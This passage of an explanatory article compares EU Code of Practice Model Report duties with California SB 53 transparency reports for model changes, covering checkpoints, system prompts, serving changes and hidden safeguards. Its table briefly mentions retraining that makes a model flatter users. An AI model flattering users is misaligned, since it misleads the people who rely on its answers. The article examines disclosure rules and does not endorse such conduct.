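Companies that sign the code must give a Model Report to the EU's AI Office, which supervises these models, before release. The report must describe the versions on offer, how their risks and safeguards differ, and the system prompt. The code, written by Samwald and colleagues, requires an update when a company has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the model's risks has been "materially undermined". Examples include material changes in what a model can do or tends to do, whether from further training, new tools or more computing power at the time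 of use.

If a company plans such a change itself, it must complete a new risk assessment and update the report before releasing the change. In other cases it has a "reasonable amount of time" to do so. The AI Office normally receives the updated report within five business days after the company approves it. Companies must also update the reports for their most capable models every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a model's capabilities and tendencies have not changed.

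The public may learn much less. Companies only have to publish a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can remove details that would weaken a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information.

The code's Transparency chapter, reproduced in the European Commission's *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali* (2025), requires companies to keep their model documentation up to date and give the relevant parts to businesses that build products on their models. If a business asks for more, it should normally get an answer within 14 days, according to Freshfields' *The final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. But a business that doesn't know about a change may not know what to ask.

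### What California requires

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), which became law on 29 September 2025, requires a developer to publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law defines frontier models as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning.

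Unlike the EU's Model Report, this report is public, although developers may redact trade secrets and security details. It must include the release date, intended uses and general restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. The law does not require a snapshot identifier or a description of changes in the model's everyday behavior.

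The law doesn't define "substantially modified" either. Large developers must instead explain, in a safety framework on their websites, how they decide when a modification is large enough to require a report. A developer could choose a high threshold, but the public could read it, and the law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about following the framework. Smaller frontier developers must also report substantial modifications but don't have to publish their criteria.

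Giving a checkpoint to an outside body mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment. Anthropic would therefore not have to publish a report just because it sent AISI a new version of Mythos Preview. Giving the same checkpoint to partners for their own use could require a report if Anthropic considered the changes substantial.

### Small, serving-level and conditional changes

Both sets of rules focus on severe harm. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Most changes that users complain about are far less serious. The table shows how the rules would probably apply to several kinds of changes, but these are interpretations, because neither text addresses most of these cases directly.

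| Change | EU code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| New checkpoint that is better at cyberattacks | New assessment before release if the risk changes materially; AI Office informed | Public report if the developer considers the change substantial |
| Retraining that makes a model flatter users | Update only if it undermines the case for accepting serious risks | Depends on the developer's threshold |
| Edited system prompt | Update only if it undermines that case | Probably no report |
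| Less reasoning at the same setting | Probably no update | Probably no report |
| Quantization, new chips or a routing fault | Probably no update unless it weakens a safeguard | Probably no report |
| Hidden safeguard that weakens some answers | AI Office informed if it counts as a safety mitigation | No clear duty to disclose it |

The EU code gives an increase in computing power as an example of a change that may require an update, because it can make a model more dangerous. A reduction, such as OpenAI's cut in thinking time, is unlikely to make a model riskier, so customers could get worse answers without the company having to report anything.

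A hidden safeguard could produce an even larger gap between what the regulator knows and what users know. Companies that sign the code must describe all their safety mitigations to the AI Office, so the office could learn about a safeguard like the one in Fable 5. But the company could leave the details out of the public summary if publishing them would make the safeguard less effective, which was Anthropic's reason for hiding it from users.

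The Future Society wants developers to publish standardized documentation for all model changes, but it would require full risk assessments only for updates that expand a model's capabilities, add features or make the model available on new platforms. By its count, 61.1% of the updates it studied could increase systemic risk, but its criteria are broad enough that even the launch of Google's Gemini app on iPhones would require a full assessment. Assessing so many updates in full would be expensive, but a dated public entry for each change would cost little and help users check whether a drop in quality coincided with an update. These entries would still omit faults that the developer hadn't noticed, such as Anthropic's routing error.
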